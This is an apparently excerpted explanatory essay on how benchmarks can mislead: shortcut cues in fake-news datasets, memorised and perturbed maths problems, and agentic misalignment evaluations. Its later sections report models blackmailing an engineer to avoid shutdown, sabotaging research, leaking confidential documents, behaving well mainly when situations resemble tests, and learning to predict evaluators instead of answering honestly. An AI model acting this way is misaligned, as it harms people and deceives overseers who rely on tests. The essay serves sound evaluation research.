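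But Haroon's evidence doesn't isolate length as the cause. Cutting every article in the first collection to 50 words lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. The model may have had plenty of other evidence, or it may still have been able to use length, since many real articles were already shorter than 50 words. The results for sarcasm are a stronger reason for doubt. A model trained on tweets reportedly gave nearly the same answer for every post in a collection of longer forum posts. Sarcastic and sincere tweets were almost equal in length, at 13.8 and 13.7 words, so that model couldn't have learned that length predicts sarcasm. Unfamiliar text can apparently push a model towards one answer for other reasons. (The paper is also inconsistent about this run, saying both that it was repeated several times and that a technical error left it incomplete.) A more direct test would be to add genuine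 text to short real articles and check whether the answer changes to "fake".

In a September 2026 audit, *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) found that a shared cue persisted under one distribution shift but weakened under another. The audit studied ISOT, a widely used collection of 21,417 real articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Since the real and fake articles came from different publishers, a model could do well by recognising Reuters. A classifier that saw only each article's subject label got a perfect score, because real and fake articles had no labels in common.

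Verma then removed the labels, the agency's name and duplicate articles. A simple word-counting classifier still had an F1 score of 0.981, down from 0.994. Deleting the thousand most informative words lowered the score only to 0.926. The remaining clues were spread throughout the house style, including weekday names and "said" in the Reuters articles and "featured image" in the others, so deleting a few suspicious words could not have removed them all.

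The audit compared three ways of choosing test articles. The F1 scores below come from test sets with the same proportion of fake articles, so they are easier to compare than the raw scores.

| Test articles | Best word-counting classifier | DistilBERT, a small language model |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Published later than the training articles | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| On subjects not used in training | 0.943 | 0.689 |

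Reuters kept its house style from year to year, so testing on later articles revealed almost nothing. Changing the subjects also changed some of the style, and both classifiers did worse. DistilBERT scored higher than the other classifier on the first two tests but much lower on the third. Part of its drop came from a poorly placed threshold, which made it call almost everything fake, but it also got worse at ranking fake articles above real ones. Developers would not have seen this problem in validation, where DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.9995, because the validation articles came from the training subjects.

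Verma also tested the classifiers on LIAR, a collection of short political statements with verdicts from fact-checkers. Their AUCs fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, and all of them were less accurate than labeling every statement real. This is good evidence that the high ISOT scores don't measure an ability to judge truth in general. It is weaker evidence about the role of house style, because LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles about 415, so the kind of text changed along with the publisher.

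### Test questions seen in training

Before Verma removed the duplicates, 19.4% of the ISOT test articles also appeared word for word in the training data. A model can label these articles correctly from memory alone. Removing them lowered the F1 score by only 0.7 points, because the classifiers did almost as well on articles they hadn't seen. The effect could be much larger on a harder task. If a model has memorized the answers to a fifth of the questions and gets 60% of the others right, it scores 68%, and removing the memorized questions would lower its score to 60%.

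Verma could count the duplicates because the whole collection is public. Testers of commercial language models usually can't search the training data, so some change the questions instead. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 GSM8K problems and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, a test they called GSM-Symbolic. Memorising the original answer doesn't help once the numbers change. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions, and they concluded that the models had limited ability to reason.

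Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of those models, using a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, and accounting for this removed the significant effect in half of the remaining cases. Five of the eight models showed no significant effect under any of four alternative prompt formats.

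The edit therefore changed two things at once, just as pasting a bird onto a new background also leaves rough edges. The reanalysis removes much of the support for a general claim about how language models reason. It doesn't prove that the other 12 models had memorised nothing, because 100 original problems are too few to reveal a small difference.

The 2024 study also added a sentence that seemed relevant but wasn't, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. Golsefid (2026) tested four models on altered versions of the same 100 problems in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. The changes included rewording, spelling mistakes, new formatting, irrelevant sentences and extra background, each at up to five levels of severity. Golsefid counted a model as having collapsed when its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the original problems. The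 stronger models handled changes of wording and format well. Google's gemini-2.5-flash also coped with irrelevant sentences and extra background, while OpenAI's smaller gpt-4o-mini collapsed on them. All four models collapsed when the prompt contained conflicting instructions.

All of these changes leave the correct answer unchanged, so they are cue swaps. Golsefid also made evidence swaps, by changing the problems so that they no longer had an answer. The models usually recognised when a problem lacked necessary information or relied on invented evidence. But when the premise was impossible, all of them, including the strongest, often calculated an answer anyway. So a model that gives the same answer however a tester rewords a problem may still answer a problem that has no answer, and rewording alone would never reveal this.

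The newest models in that test, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, date from 2025, and models released since then are far better at mathematics, so the 2024 scores shouldn't be applied to them. A tester who wants to know which evidence a newer model uses still has to make both kinds of change and check that a renumbered problem is no harder than the original.

### Training on cases like the test

Developers also test how language models behave when they act as agents with access to email, files and other tools. In 2025, researchers placed models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learned that a company planned to shut it down and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude, tried to blackmail the engineer.

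*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this behaviour. Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of a model declining to act unethically in scenarios that resembled the test, where the model had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. It also tried a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved in test scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

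| Additional training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with the model behaving well | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with the model also explaining its values | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas, with a twenty-eighth as much data as the row above | About 1% |

The last two methods look equally good on this test, but training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained to give advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

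Released models provide similar evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But it misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on scenarios like the test. *AM-Bench* (2026), a separate set of agent tests, found that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well and fully explained why in 85.4% of cases, compared with 99.5% for the later Sonnet 4.6. That fits the explanation of Kutasov and colleagues, but these models differ in many other ways, and 85.4% was still the second-best result in the comparison. Reasons also become weaker evidence of good conduct once developers train a model to give them.

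A model may learn to treat resemblance to a test as a cue, behaving well when a situation looks like its training scenarios but not in others that offer the same temptation. In one published case, training on scenarios similar to the test cut misbehaviour in the test from 22% to 15% but did not improve results in the audits. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, so a test that always used the name Claude would have underestimated how often the model misbehaves when a company gives it another name.

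The format of a test can matter in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose mainly because nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of conversations, which had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent. When they added descriptions of tools to some of these conversations, the model improved faster on the agent tests, although it never needed the tools. The users' requests stayed the same, which supports their explanation, but they also made the accompanying instructions more varied.

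*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that, after training based on written principles, versions of a small open model from OpenAI gave no severely misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But in an agent test, two of them forwarded confidential documents to an outside address, which the original model declined to do when given the same prompt. Milder problems had appeared in 15% to 40.5% of the trained models' answers to the questions, compared with 1% of the original's, but a check for severe problems alone would have missed this warning.

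Testers can still find failures by writing new scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. New scenarios are most useful before developers train models on similar ones. Kutasov and colleagues avoided a similar problem by running most of their experiments on models that had finished their initial training before the blackmail test became public, so the initial training data could not have included descriptions of it.

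### Honest answers and predictions of the evaluator

The evaluator can also have the same blind spot as the model. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used to score Claude's answers. This worked even worse than selecting them with an AI judge that checked only whether the model had behaved well. They think the preference model was too similar to Claude and was equally poor at judging how an agent should behave in these situations. Adding more scenarios would not have fixed this as long as the preference model did the scoring.

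*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers what can go wrong even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. In one example, a model says whether code is correct, and a human engineer checks its answers. The developers want the model to report what it believes about the code, which the paper defines as giving the answer it considers most probable. But the model could instead learn to predict what the engineer will think.

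Let *Y* be the truth about a piece of code, *E* the engineer's best judgement and *D* the model's answer. The model gets a reward of 1 when *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise. Suppose the engineer is right about every piece of code in training, so that *E* = *Y*. Then a model that can recognise correct code gets full reward by answering honestly, and so does a model that predicts the engineer's judgement. The two give different answers only when the code contains a bug that the engineer would miss.

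The paper proves that training may produce the model that predicts the evaluator if all of the following hold:

1. The reward depends on the evaluator's best judgement.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations.
3. The training method has no preference among models that earn the highest possible reward in training.

The proof shows that perfect feedback on the model's answers can't guarantee honesty under these conditions. Training could still produce an honest model, but the proof doesn't establish how likely that is. A real training method might favour honest answers, perhaps because they are easier to learn, but the developers would need evidence of that beyond the training scores.

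The setting is also simpler than real life. Each question is about something definite, such as whether a piece of code is correct, and the model and its developers describe the world using the same set of facts. The model isn't mistaken about what it observes. The evaluator understands how the world works and makes mistakes only for lack of information. Without these assumptions, it could be hard to define an honest answer, for instance if the model's concepts didn't correspond to anything in the question.

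A related theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If the mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, every model that earns the highest possible reward will predict the evaluator's judgments, so none of them will be honest. The theorem also requires other technical conditions, including that the model's answer doesn't affect the facts it is asked about. Random mistakes are less harmful, because a model can't predict them and may still do best by giving its honest view.

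The same problem can reverse the result of a test. Suppose a test contains 1,000 pieces of code, 50 of which have bugs that the engineer would miss. One model finds and reports every bug, while the other perfectly predicts what the engineer would say about each piece of code.

| Who decides the correct answers | Honest model's score | Evaluator-predicting model's score |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | 95% | 100% |
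| Someone who knows where all the bugs are | 100% | 95% |

Testing the two models on code from another company or in another programming language wouldn't distinguish them if the same engineer marked the answers. The tester needs cases where the engineer would be wrong and the tester knows the truth in some other way. The tester could plant subtle bugs in working code and hide them from the engineer, or wait until a program fails in use. Planted bugs test only the kinds of mistake the tester can think of, and waiting may do too much harm if the failure is serious. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that use more than a model's answers, such as feedback based on its internal signals, but the paper doesn't offer one that works.
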